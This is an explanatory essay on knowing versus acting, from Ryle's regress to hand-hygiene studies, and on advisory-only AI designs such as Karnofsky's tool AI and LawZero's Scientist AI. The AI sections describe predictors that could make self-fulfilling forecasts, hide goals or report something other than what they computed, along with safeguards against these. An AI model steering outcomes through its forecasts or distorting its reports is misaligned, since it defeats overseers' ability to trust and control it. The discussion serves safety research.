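# Can knowing how to solve a problem be separated from being able to act on it?

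## The claim that a problem calls for either teaching or research

Philosophers have long studied the relation between knowing how to solve a problem and acting on that knowledge. Psychologists and public-health researchers study it too, because people often fail to do what they know they should. The modern philosophical debate began with Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher who argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that having a skill is different from knowing a set of facts. The question has also mattered in the design of artificial intelligence since about 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote about "tool AI". An AI system that acts by itself, for example by sending messages or moving money, can do damage before anybody notices. If knowledge can be separated from action, developers could build systems that supply the knowledge and leave the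 acting to people.

A short argument for building such systems is that for any problem, either somebody knows a solution and everyone else need only learn it, or nobody does and research has to find it. Teaching and research both produce information, which an AI can produce without doing anything else, and people can then act on it. The premise about problems is the teach-or-research claim, which has no canonical author. The wording here is a reconstruction of an idea that several proposals for AI seem to rely on, and none of the writers named below puts it in this form.

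The solution to any problem is either known or unknown, so no evidence could count against that division. The rest of the claim could be false. People who lack a known solution may need to do more than learn it, and research may be unable to find the unknown solutions unless the AI acts in the world.

An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a program that notices a failed server, picks a repair and runs it. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* gives a similar definition, but adds that the system perceives its environment and has a degree of autonomy. An advisory-only AI outputs only information for people, who decide on and carry out every action. An example is a program that reports the failed server and lists possible repairs for the engineer on duty. The term covers both types that LessWrong's wiki page *Oracle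 AI* distinguishes, an "Advisor" that works out what people ought to do and a "Question-Answerer".

A system that gives advice and one that acts can be almost the same internally. *Tools versus agents*, an online post, describes two systems that both begin by calculating which action would best achieve what the user asked for. The tool then summarises the calculation, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the alternatives, while the agent executes the action. If asked to prevent human suffering, the tool might list both killing everybody and curing every disease, and a person would pick the cure.

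### Why the claim appeals

If the claim holds, an AI that teaches and does research gives nearly all the benefit of one that acts, and people who refuse to build agents lose little except speed. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's long essay *Keep the Future Human*, comes closest to saying this outright. Aguirre thinks that without the most powerful autonomous systems "we may lose surprisingly little". He argues that better nuclear physics does not require an AI nuclear physicist, because the world already has nuclear physicists, who would make enormous use of better tools, as would biologists and chemists. He grants that curing all diseases would take longer, and considers that a real loss. But his "Tool AI" includes narrow systems that act by themselves, such as a program that bids in auctions, so his confidence does not fully apply to an AI that never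 acts.

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes drew a stricter line in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019). His "oracle" only answers questions, and he proposed a rule that outside auditors might be able to verify: the most capable systems may do nothing "except output pixels onto a screen". He thought oracles could deliver the main benefits of advanced AI, including new technology and clearer thinking about decisions. When a reader asked about a phone assistant that reports the weather and can also call a hospital, Byrnes answered that the phone call makes it an agent. He made the large assumption that engineers could make an oracle safe and honest. In 2022 he added a note saying that the post has errors and no longer reflects his thinking.

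In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern describes the appeal of AI systems that leave people to approve and execute every action as "giving equivalently superintelligent results without the risk", but argues that such systems will be less capable and less valuable than agents.

None of these writers measured what people would lose by doing without agents. "Surprisingly little" is a judgement, and whether it is a good one depends on how much can go wrong between getting an answer and solving the problem.

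### What the claim takes for granted

Philosophers distinguish knowing that from knowing how. Knowing that is knowledge of a fact, which a sentence can state, such as a tourist's knowledge that Turin is in Italy. Knowing how is knowledge of how to do something, such as play a scale on the piano. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives a case in which someone seems to have the first without the second. A swimming instructor points at a swimmer and tells a learner that "that is a way in which you could swim too". The learner believes this true statement, and so has a correct answer to the question of how to swim, but may still drown if thrown into the pool. Ryle wrote that "truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated". Other philosophers reply that knowing how is still knowledge of facts, grasped in a practical way that the learner lacks, and the dispute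 is open.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge a person uses but has not stated, and perhaps cannot state. For example, most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd but could not list the features they went by. Execution is everything between having a solution and solving the problem, including skill, money, materials, motive, authority and coordination. Villagers who know that boiling water makes it safe to drink still need fuel, a pot and somebody to tend the fire.

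With these terms in hand, the argument for advisory-only AI turns out to need four assumptions.

1. Experts can pass on what they know.
2. People who have the answer will carry it out.
3. An AI's answer reaches its users intact.
4. Research can find unknown solutions without the AI acting.

Assumptions 1 and 2 are implicit in the phrase "need only learn it", and they would matter even if nobody had ever built a computer. Assumption 3 becomes relevant when the teacher is a machine. The user has to give the system the relevant facts of the case, the system has to report what it has worked out, and the user has to understand the report. The research half of the claim depends on assumption 4.

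A failure of any one of them counts against advisory-only AI, and in favor of agents, only where a system that could act would have done better. That varies a good deal from problem to problem.

### Four problems

Long multiplication finds 347 × 86 by adding 347 × 6 = 2,082 and 347 × 80 = 27,760 to get 29,842. A teacher can write the whole procedure on one sheet of paper, including the multiplication table. A pupil who follows the sheet needs only a pencil to get the answer, and can check it by multiplying in the other order. Only the third assumption is at all doubtful, because an AI might give a wrong digit or the pupil might miscopy one, but the check would catch either mistake. The claim that a problem calls for either teaching or research is therefore right for long multiplication. If every problem were like this, the only reason to want an agent would be to save time.

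Riding a bicycle is a difficult case for assumption 1. Michael Polanyi made it the standard example of tacit knowledge in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), where he wrote that there are "things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride well.

Researchers have worked out good instructions for riding a bicycle that somebody could give her, but a beginner who has memorised them will most likely still fall off. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a program that learned by trial and error to ride a simulated bicycle, and analyses which measurements drove its steering. The program steers into the direction of a fall, and it counter-steers. To turn left, it first steers right, which moves the points where the tyres touch the ground to the right and makes the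 bicycle lean left. It then turns the handlebar left, into the lean, and follows the curve.

Polanyi anticipated both points. He accepted that studies of motion can identify parts of a skill, but he pointed out that people had the skill before anyone studied it, and that learning the parts is not the same as learning to coordinate them. To the objection that people do teach cycling, he replied that the lesson depends on the pupil's own "intelligent and dexterous effort", by which the pupil discovers something the teacher could not say. So experts can pass the skill on, but not in words alone. Cycling may take only an afternoon of practice, but other skills he discusses require more. A medical student who has learned the symptoms of diseases from a textbook cannot use them without practice at the bedside, and a taxonomist may need many years to become expert at classifying new insects.

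Hand-washing on a hospital ward takes very little skill and is easy to learn about. Ignaz Semmelweis showed in the nineteenth century that it reduced childbed fever. Silva, Antunes and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Have to Do, but I Don’t Do It*, observed 51 staff in one department of a Portuguese hospital three times each, and tested their knowledge only afterwards so that the questions would not affect their behaviour. On average, staff cleaned their hands on 60.13% of the occasions that called for it, with individuals ranging from about 21% to 96%. Test scores were a poor predictor of how often someone did so. The correlation was 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a group that size.

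Knowledge may still make a difference, because with 51 people the data would fit a true correlation anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.45. Some knowledge was also missing, since only 41.2% gave the right minimum time for an alcohol rub. Sandbekken and Løyland (2025), in *Healthcare workers’ knowledge, beliefs, and thoughts on improving hand hygiene practices*, likewise report interviews with nursing-home staff who knew that hand hygiene mattered but were less sure when and how to do it. Better teaching would presumably help both groups, and one can even argue that every failure of execution is missing knowledge of some kind.

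*From Knowledge to Practice* (2025) reports that hand-hygiene compliance at a Tunisian hospital rose from 21% in 2019 to 40% in 2023, although staff knowledge declined in eight specific areas. The hospital had adopted a World Health Organization programme that combines training with better supplies, monitoring, feedback and reminders. The programme may not explain the whole increase, because the Covid-19 pandemic fell between the two measurements, and compliance before clean or aseptic procedures dropped from 52% to 37%. Still, the overall rise is hard to explain if lack of knowledge was what had held staff back.

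WHO's *Infection prevention and control* puts hand hygiene compliance at 64.5% in high-income countries and 9.1% in low-income ones. UNICEF's *Progress on water, sanitation, hygiene, environmental cleaning and waste management* (2026) reports that in 2025 some 8% of the world's health care facilities, covering 652 million people, had no working place to clean hands, either where staff treat patients or at the toilets. A nurse in one of them may know the guidelines by heart and still be unable to follow them.

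Assumption 2 is the doubtful one here, because of motive and habit in Portugal and because of plumbing elsewhere. It is unclear how much an agent would add. It could order the alcohol gel and chase the supplier, or watch the ward and send reminders, and those are real parts of execution, but the nurse would still have to wash her own hands.

When a disease has no cure, there is nothing to teach yet, so the argument depends entirely on assumption 4. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants AI that proposes theories and never acts. But he acknowledges in *AI Scientists* (2023) that many causal theories will fit any set of data, even an infinite one, unless the data include the results of experiments on every possible cause. Suppose patients who take a certain vitamin recover more often. The vitamin may cure them, or healthier people may be more likely to buy vitamins. To find out, somebody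 has to intervene, which means changing something to see what follows. In this case, that means giving the vitamin to some patients, withholding it from others and comparing the results.

That somebody can be a person, because Assumption 4 rules out only the AI's acting and leaves scientists free to run every trial the AI suggests. But it is unclear whether research with people at each step would find the cure, or how long patients would wait for it. Once the cure is found, it is a known solution, and the other three assumptions apply again. Surgeons may have to practise a new technique, and clinics may have to find the money. Assumption 3 matters more here than in the multiplication example, because no doctor can check a proposed treatment the way a pupil checks a sum, and an answer passed on without its doubts and exceptions could kill people.

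### Three meanings of "separate"

In these cases knowledge and action are separate in different senses, which are easy to confuse. Two things can be conceptually distinct even if they always occur together. Having a heart and having kidneys, for example, are different properties, although every vertebrate with one has the other. Ryle and his critics are arguing about whether knowing how to swim is conceptually distinct from knowing facts about swimming.

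Two things may also occur separately in fact, and observers have to establish whether they do. For example, the Portuguese staff knew the rule but did not follow it. Conversely, the cyclist can ride but cannot explain how.

It may also be possible to design a system that knows how to solve a problem but cannot act on it. Building such a system is an engineering question, and stopping its owners from changing it later is partly a political one. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues state a principle for building one, that understanding "can be disentangled from preference" over how the world turns out.

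Whether an AI can usefully advise and never act depends on three questions: whether knowing a solution and being able to act on it are different things, how often people and machines have one without the other, and whether anyone can keep them apart on purpose. Answering one settles little about the others. If philosophers agreed that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, beginners would still fall off bicycles after being told how to ride. Some nurses know they should wash their hands but don't. Nobody wanted that separation, and it is no evidence that an AI company can maintain one it does want when customers ask it to let the system finish the work. Equally, a failure to find knowledge without action would not show that engineers could never produce it, just as pure sodium does not occur in nature but chemists make it by the tonne.

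## The case for an AI that knows but does not act

The physicist David Deutsch has given the most sweeping argument that problems go unsolved for lack of knowledge. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that any physical change somebody might want to bring about, within any stated time and resources, is either forbidden by the laws of nature or "achievable, given the right knowledge". *All Problems Are Solvable*, a note on a conversation between Deutsch and the writer Sam Harris, gives the reason. If something stayed out of reach however much anybody knew, that would itself be a regularity of nature, and so a matter of physical law.

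Deutsch concludes that problems are soluble, meaning that the right knowledge would solve them. Eliason's *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch* quotes a passage that blames all evils on insufficient knowledge. Deutsch told Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that this includes war. He was not writing about AI advisers, but his argument extends easily to them, since a system that kept producing knowledge would supply whatever was needed to solve every problem that physics allows anyone to solve.

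The blog post *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* interprets Deutsch's argument as a claim that nothing except physical law makes the knowledge of how to solve a problem unobtainable. The post concedes that the argument sounds like a tautology, since people who know how to solve a problem obviously know how to solve it.

That reply defends research, but it gives less support to the idea that people need only learn the answer, because Deutsch's "knowledge" covers much more than answers. He counts any information that, once physically embodied in a suitable environment, tends to cause itself to remain there, which includes genes. It presumably also includes a cyclist's sense of balance and whatever a hospital director would have to know to get a ministry to fund a sink. With a definition this broad, it may well be true that only knowledge is missing. But an adviser can pass on only the part that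 can be put into words or diagrams.

### Calculating an action and carrying it out

Holden Karnofsky's argument is narrower and concerns how programmers write software. In 2012 he published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected advanced AI to be an agent and worked on how to give it safe goals. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the part in which he argued that far more general AI could work the way Google Maps does. Google Maps considers many routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one. The driver can ask for another route or ignore the suggestion.

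He had sketched such a program a year earlier in emails to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In the version that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discuss, it runs in four steps:

1. Work out from the user's request how good each possible outcome would be.
2. Predict, from a fixed set of data, what each available action would lead to.
3. Score the outcomes and keep the action with the best score.
4. Report that action and its likely consequences on a screen that the user can explore.

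An agent would differ from the tool only in the fourth step, so a programmer who can find that step can choose which kind of system to build. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception from the tool, because nothing in the program scores the report by its effect on the reader. If more data would help, the program can list what to collect and why, and leave the collecting to people. However, Karnofsky expected people to stop reviewing some types of request once they had proved harmless, which would let the tool act a little.

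Tallinn replied that the arrangement was unstable because somebody could write a trivial "master" program that kept asking the tool which data to send over the internet to reach some goal, such as removing the oxygen from the atmosphere, and then sent them. Karnofsky agreed that such an extension would probably be easy, and that the tool would be "enormously dangerous" even without it, since it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who let other people keep a check on them. He added that hooking Google Maps up to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers.

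Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, objected to the first three steps. He had argued that an AI needs goals just to decide how to think, because it has to pick superhumanly good answers out of a vast number of possible ones. Karnofsky found this vague, and pointed out that existing software already searches for good answers without any overarching goal. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Yudkowsky conceded that tools might be somewhat safer but thought that getting the mathematics right for one "isn't much easier". Another commenter observed that a person who followed a long and clever plan without understanding it could take over the world by accident.

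Karnofsky had a good case for the software of 2012, since programmers wrote each step and could see where the calculation stopped. Developers of today's leading models instead train a neural network on human text and then reward it for answers that people or automatic graders approve of, and nobody can point to the line of code where it scores its options. Developers can still withhold the fourth step by giving the network no tools. But if training has left a goal in the network, that goal could shape its report, which is the only thing users of a tool can rely on.

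### A theorist who never experiments

Yoshua Bengio proposes training the network so that it has no such goal. In 2023, he took as his model a theoretical physicist who reads everything, including the results of other people's experiments, but never performs one. He divided the work between two networks. One proposes theories, each roughly in proportion to its probability given the data. The other learns from the first to answer questions by averaging over the theories. Bengio considered the theory network the safest kind of AI. He called the network that answers questions an "AI Agent", because someone could ask it how to achieve a goal and then act on the answer.

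The averaging is meant to keep the system from being more confident than its evidence allows. Suppose the evidence on a new pesticide fits two theories. One has a probability of 90% and implies no danger to bees, and the other has a probability of 10% and implies a 50% chance that the local bees die out. The averaged risk is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5%. A system that used only the more likely theory would report no risk. Bengio proposed rejecting any action whose averaged risk of major harm exceeded a tiny threshold that people would choose.

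In 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit building a system of this kind called Scientist AI. Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero describe agency as resting on three pillars, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason. The researchers argue that removing any one pillar greatly reduces the danger, and they want Scientist AI to have high intelligence, few affordances and almost no goal-directedness.

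Karnofsky's tool lacks affordances, or ways to affect the world, and he assumed that ordinary software has no goals to remove. LawZero has reason to work on both affordances and goals. Fornasiere and colleagues write that an intelligent, goal-directed system with no affordances could not affect the world, but a system whose forecasts people act on always has at least one affordance.

Training data is the first possible source of goals. People write to persuade or to sell, and a model that learns to continue their sentences may pick up their aims along with their knowledge. LawZero therefore wants to rewrite the data so that each claim comes with its source, a process it calls contextualization. If people filled the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model would start repeating them. In the rewritten data, each page becomes a record that a certain person made the claim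 on a certain date, which is true even if the claim is false. The system then has to judge whether the Earth is flat by working out what best explains all the records together. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven results enter the data as plain facts.

Users can then ask about the world instead of about what people write. The interviewer Robert Wiblin describes this as a change from "What would a human say next?" to "What is probably true?" According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the change should also weaken the trick of telling a chatbot to ignore its instructions, because the system would treat that sentence as something somebody wrote.

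The rewriting is still largely a plan. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) states what the rewriting has to achieve but gives no finished method. The design also rules out starting from an existing language model, so LawZero would have to train its own from scratch.

Scientist AI has two parts. A generator proposes hypotheses and lines of reasoning, and an estimator assigns a probability to each statement. If a doctor asks whether a drug will help with a lung disease, the generator might propose that the drug blocks a certain enzyme and that the enzyme causes the inflammation. The estimator then gives the probability of each proposal, and the probability that the drug works if both are true. Only the estimator has to be neutral, because a generator that produced self-serving arguments would do little damage as long as the estimator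 rated them fairly, much as a judge can listen to partisan lawyers. When two theories fit the data equally well, the system averages over them and has no goal of running the experiment that would decide between them, which may mean fewer discoveries.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Rewards are the other possible source of a goal. If developers rewarded the estimator (called the predictor in the 2026 paper) whenever its forecasts came true, it could improve its score by forecasting better or by making self-fulfilling forecasts. LawZero compares making self-fulfilling forecasts to a footballer on Brazil's team predicting that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then losing on purpose.

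Under the proposed remedy, consequence invariance, training never uses a prediction's effects to decide how to change the predictor. The predictor learns only from a fixed set of records. This excludes ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and then receives a score for the result. Developers also cannot choose among trained versions by how well each did in use. Events that follow a prediction may enter the data for the next training run, but only as ordinary records.

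A bank run illustrates the case for an AI that knows but does not act, because publishing a forecast can change whether the bank fails. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this month if nobody publishes a forecast. A published forecast below 20% would keep depositors calm and leave the chance at 5%, but a forecast of 20% or higher would start a run and raise the chance to 99%. The system could then publish either 5% or 99% and be correct, because the chance of failure would match the forecast it published.

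A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and survival as 0, so lower scores are better. A correct forecast of probability p then has an average penalty of p × (1 − p), which is 0.0475 for 5% and 0.0099 for 99%. Even without any malice in the AI, training that minimised this penalty after the event would therefore favour the 99% forecast, which ruins the bank, because a near-certain event is easier to predict.

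LawZero's solution, which draws on earlier research on oracles, is to ask the predictor only counterfactual questions during training. For example, it might ask how likely the bank would be to fail if the published forecast were 5%, or if it were 99%. The correct answers are 5% and 99%. Because the question specifies the published number, the predictor cannot choose between a calm month and a run. Training compares its answers with what the existing data support, so what later happens to the bank has no effect.

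The scaffold, a separate program with rules that people write and audit, picks the number to publish. It searches for forecasts that would still be correct after publication, and here it finds both 5% and 99%. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing between such candidates without regard to the consequences, for example by taking the one that commits to least. Bengio and colleagues also let the scaffold choose the one with less predicted harm, which is 5%. The system then steers the outcome, but by a rule that an auditor can read.

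Sometimes any forecast would be wrong once published. For example, a forecast of 50% or more might lead the central bank to step in and cut the risk to 10%, while a lower forecast would leave the risk at 80%. The scaffold would then have to release the least inaccurate forecast, or none.

The method depends on accurate answers to the counterfactual questions, and Fornasiere and colleagues call getting them an open problem. Few banks have failed because of an AI's forecast, so the predictor would have to extrapolate from panics with other causes. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding to the data small artificial cases in which a forecast affects its own outcome.

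Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance exactly, in terms of relabelling future events. The relabelling must leave the past and all of the system's initial probabilities unchanged, as when heads and tails are swapped in every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if it would change the relabelled predictor in the same way as the original. In their example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and each forecast affects its next move. A fully invariant predictor could not draw the marker towards +5 from both sides, because the mirror image of that behaviour draws it towards −5, and the two would have to be identical. It could still draw the marker towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The property therefore protects only against goals that some relabelling would change, and Bengio and colleagues do not work out how many dangerous goals that leaves.

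### What the 2026 paper proves

The designers name a harmful event in advance. Before the scaffold releases an answer, the predictor estimates how likely that event is if the system answers and how likely it is if the system doesn't. The scaffold withholds the answer if the difference is too large. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance of harm from releasing that estimate, so the scaffold withholds it.

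The predictor is in effect checking itself, so one with a hidden aim could underestimate the harm its own answers do. Bengio and colleagues' theorem puts an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if, even with this check in place, it would raise the probability of the harmful event by more than a set amount compared with a system that never answers.

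The proof compares every possible predictor with an ideal one, whose probabilities follow from the starting assumptions and the data by the rules of probability. It sorts the predictors into bands according to how far they depart from the ideal. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. Let C be a limit on how many times larger training can make that share. Then, at every step of training:

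probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To take invented figures, if at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous in any band, and training could multiply that share by no more than 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute R or C directly in practice, and that the theorem is simple algebra for anyone who accepts that C exists. The argument therefore depends on the reasons for thinking that R and C are both small.

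Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In an example they offer only as an illustration, the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harming 100 users would take 100 wrongly approved replies to each, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10 to the power of −20,000. The theorem does not assume independence, but this share is so small almost entirely because the example does. A predictor that gave too little weight to harm that builds up slowly might make thousands of the errors at once, and such predictors need not be rare. They concede in an appendix that predictors making the harmful errors could be far more common if those errors barely affect the training score.

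The argument that C is small relies on consequence invariance. If the effects of predictions never influence training, then training can favour dangerous predictors only by accident. That is plausible, but the paper reports no experiments. It proposes testing the argument by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but the claim would remain unproved if the search found none.

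The argument has further conditions. The ideal predictor must itself be safe with the check in place, and it might not be, because the small risks from many answers could add up to a large one. The data must not have been rigged. The check also treats silence as the safe choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis. One example would be an emergency doctor waiting for an answer.

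The theorem does not cover misuse by people or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which are two of the most common ways for advice to go wrong. For example, an honest predictor will miss a drug's side effect if the data contain no hint of it. The theorem also does not cover agents that somebody builds on top of the predictor.

### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues raise and answer several objections themselves. One is that accuracy is a goal like any other, so a capable system would seek more data and computing power to become more accurate. They reply that training uses a fixed set of data and so never rewards the predictor for acquiring anything. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long scheme harder to carry out. This reply deals well with goals that training would reward, but for goals that arise by accident, they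 again rely on the claim that dangerous predictors are rare.

A network might compute one thing and report another, and this is harder to rule out. Researchers call the task of uncovering what a model has actually computed "eliciting latent knowledge", and nobody has fully solved it. In LawZero's design, the generator has to state its reasons in ordinary sentences, and the predictor has to give each one a probability consistent with the final answer. A made-up rationale would tend to create inconsistencies, which training penalises. Bengio and colleagues admit that this method covers only what the system can put into words, and that a network could produce coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety.

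Another objection is that the predictor would get little direct practice at judging what is true on the subjects where people most want advice. Outside science and mathematics, nearly all the training data would be records of what somebody said. The reply is that whenever a record contains a claim, training also makes the predictor estimate whether the claim is true, and the estimate has to fit with everything else in the data. Bengio and colleagues assume, subject to experimental testing, that this will work in fields with few verified facts.

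None of these replies deals with Tallinn's master program. Anyone who can ask the predictor "if I do this, will that happen?" about a long list of actions can write Karnofsky's loop around it and carry out the best one. Fornasiere and colleagues would limit access for that kind of reason. The public could ask only factual questions, not what an agent such as an expert chemist would do in their place. A second copy of the system would filter out questions with dangerous answers. These restrictions would apply to outside users, but the owner could lift them, perhaps under commercial pressure.

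LawZero wants to use the predictor soon as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other AI systems, an idea already in Bengio's 2023 post. Bengio and colleagues also allow a scaffold to combine an untrusted agent with a predictor that checks its proposals. They note that the whole system may then be an agent even though the predictor is not. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as the direction of the organization's current research. In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues still listed the safety case for such systems as future work.

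## Is knowing how to do something the same as knowing facts?

Karnofsky's tool and LawZero's predictor both output statements, such as "this route is fastest" or "this drug will probably work". If knowing how to do something just meant knowing the right facts, people could apparently learn any skill from such a system. Intellectualism is the view that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Ryle attacked it in his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society in November 1945, four years before *The Concept of Mind*.

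In the printed address, *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), Ryle asks which truths a clever chess player knows that would be news to a stupid one. Suppose the clever player tells his opponent every rule and maxim he can think of, and the opponent memorises them all. The opponent may still play badly. He may not think of the right maxim when he needs it, or he may think of it and not see how it applies to the position in front of him. (Language models, too, sometimes state a method correctly and then fail to follow it.)

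Paul Snowdon separates Ryle's claim that knowing how is not a kind of knowing that from his claim that knowing how to do something is an ability to do it. A person could accept either claim without the other.

### The regress argument

Ryle's best-known argument is directed at the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting a fact. It runs as follows.

1. Suppose an action is intelligent only if the person first considers a fact about how to do it, and considers it intelligently.
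2. Considering a fact is itself something people do, and they can do it well or badly.
3. So considering the fact intelligently requires first considering another fact, about how to do that.
4. The same applies to the other fact, and so on without end.
5. Nobody could then begin to act intelligently. But people do, so the supposition is false.

A cook who knows hundreds of facts about eggs still has to pick out the one about lowering the heat when her omelette browns too fast. That takes sense. If having sense meant consulting a further fact about which facts to consult, she would have to pick out that fact too, and so on without end. Ryle compares this to a world in which everybody hopes to borrow money and nobody has any to lend.

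Ryle adds a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion, but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this as one more premise and still doesn't see it. The teacher can go on adding premises forever. Ryle concludes that the pupil lacks the ability to move from some facts to others, and that no extra fact will supply it. The philosopher Jason Stanley has replied that a pupil who really understood the word "if" would be disposed to draw the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the theory of meaning behind this reply controversial. The reply also supports part of Ryle's view, because it makes understanding a sentence partly a matter of being ready to do something.

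Step 1 of the regress is the easiest to reject. Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that a person leaving a room knows that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, and acts on that knowledge without stopping to consider it. If people can act on facts in this way, the regress never starts.

Stanley and Timothy Williamson objected to the move from step 2 to step 3. They argued that only intentional actions draw on knowing how. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips by accident does not. Similarly, a driver who brakes at a red light may register the light without intending to, in which case she needs no further knowledge of how to register it.

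Ryle's defenders have revised the argument so that it doesn't require anyone to consult a fact. In one version, a person who uses a fact must know how to use it, which for an intellectualist means knowing another fact. Stanley answered that this version would also undermine Ryle's own view, because if using knowledge always takes further know-how, then so does using know-how.

A better version of the regress argument relies on intelligence instead of intention. A driver who remembers to check her blind spot shows good sense, even though she didn't set out to remember. The intellectualist has to explain how the right fact came to her at the right moment. Stanley's explanation is that automatic mechanisms bring it to mind. Ellen Fridland argues in *Problems with Intellectualism* that this cannot adequately explain skilled action, even if it stops the regress. Her objection seems fair, because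 if a mechanism brings the right fact to the driver's mind, then a good part of the driver's skill is in the mechanism, and a complete list of the facts she knows would leave it out.

The regress therefore refutes the view that every intelligent act begins with consulting facts, but not the view that a skilled person's knowledge consists of facts that guide her without her consulting them. Ryle might not have seen this as a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* argues that recent writers misread him when they restate the dispute in terms of mental representations, because that begs the question against him.

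### Stanley and Williamson's definition

For half a century most philosophers sided with Ryle. Stanley and Williamson reopened the question in *Knowing How* (2001) with an argument from grammar. Somebody who knows where to find an Italian newspaper knows an answer to the question of where to find one, such as that the station kiosk sells them. "Tiffany knows how to make an espresso" has the same form, so it should mean that Tiffany knows an answer to the question of how to make one. One answer is enough, since a person can know how to make pasta from a single recipe. Tiffany doesn't have to put the answer into words. She can demonstrate it and think "this is a way for me to do it".

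The argument depends heavily on English. Italian has both *Mario sa come nuotare*, literally "Mario knows how to swim", and *Mario sa nuotare*, "Mario knows to swim", and some philosophers think the longer sentence can be true even if Mario can't swim. Russian has a separate verb for practical knowledge, and that verb never introduces a question. Intellectualists reply that if the Russian sentence is a correct translation of the English one, it is true in the same circumstances, whatever its grammar. That may be so, but then grammar gives no more reason to start from the English sentence than from the Russian one.

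A more serious difficulty is that the definition, as it stands, is too easy to satisfy. The swimming instructor's pupil satisfies it. Rusu (2025) points out in *Practical Modes of Presentation* that a footballer also satisfies it if he knows that he should kick the ball in a certain way to score, even if he doesn't know how to score. Stanley and Williamson saw the problem and gave their own example of Hannah, who can't ride a bicycle but learns by watching John that his way of riding is a way for her to ride too.

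They dealt with Hannah by distinguishing what a person knows from how she thinks of it, which philosophers call its mode of presentation. Suppose John looks into a mirror, takes it for a window, and sees a man whose trousers are on fire. John believes that *that man's* trousers are on fire. He doesn't believe that *his own* are, although he is that man. On Stanley and Williamson's theory there is only one fact here, which John could grasp in two ways, and only one of them would send him running for water. Likewise, Hannah and a cyclist can know the same fact about riding, but only the cyclist grasps it under a practical mode of presentation. The full definition is then:

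Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if she knows of some way of riding that it is a way for her to ride, and she thinks of that way under a practical mode of presentation.

### Whether "practical" just means "able"

The definition distinguishes Hannah from the cyclist only by the word "practical", and the obvious worry is that this names the difference without explaining it. The philosopher John Koethe objected in 2002 that the word already relies on the notion of knowing how, which the definition was meant to explain. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that appealing to practical ways of thinking cannot adequately deal with cases like Hannah's. Stanley and Williamson themselves admitted, in a passage quoted in Barker's *Knowing How and Being Able* (2024), that thinking of a way practically "undoubtedly entails the possession of certain complex dispositions".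 If these include a disposition to make the right movements on a bicycle, that sounds very much like an ability to ride one.

In 2011 Stanley tried to do without the phrase. "That is how you could swim" can mean how you could swim after training, or how you could swim in your present physical state. He suggested that a beginner at the pool learns only how she could swim after training, and that to know how to swim she would have to know how she could swim in her present state. Glick's counterexample is Mary, a skilled swimmer who loses her memory and forgets how she swims, though her body is unchanged. Someone shows her a recording of herself swimming the day before and tells her, correctly, that she could swim like that in her present state. She now knows the fact that Stanley's account requires, but she would still drown if she tried to swim.

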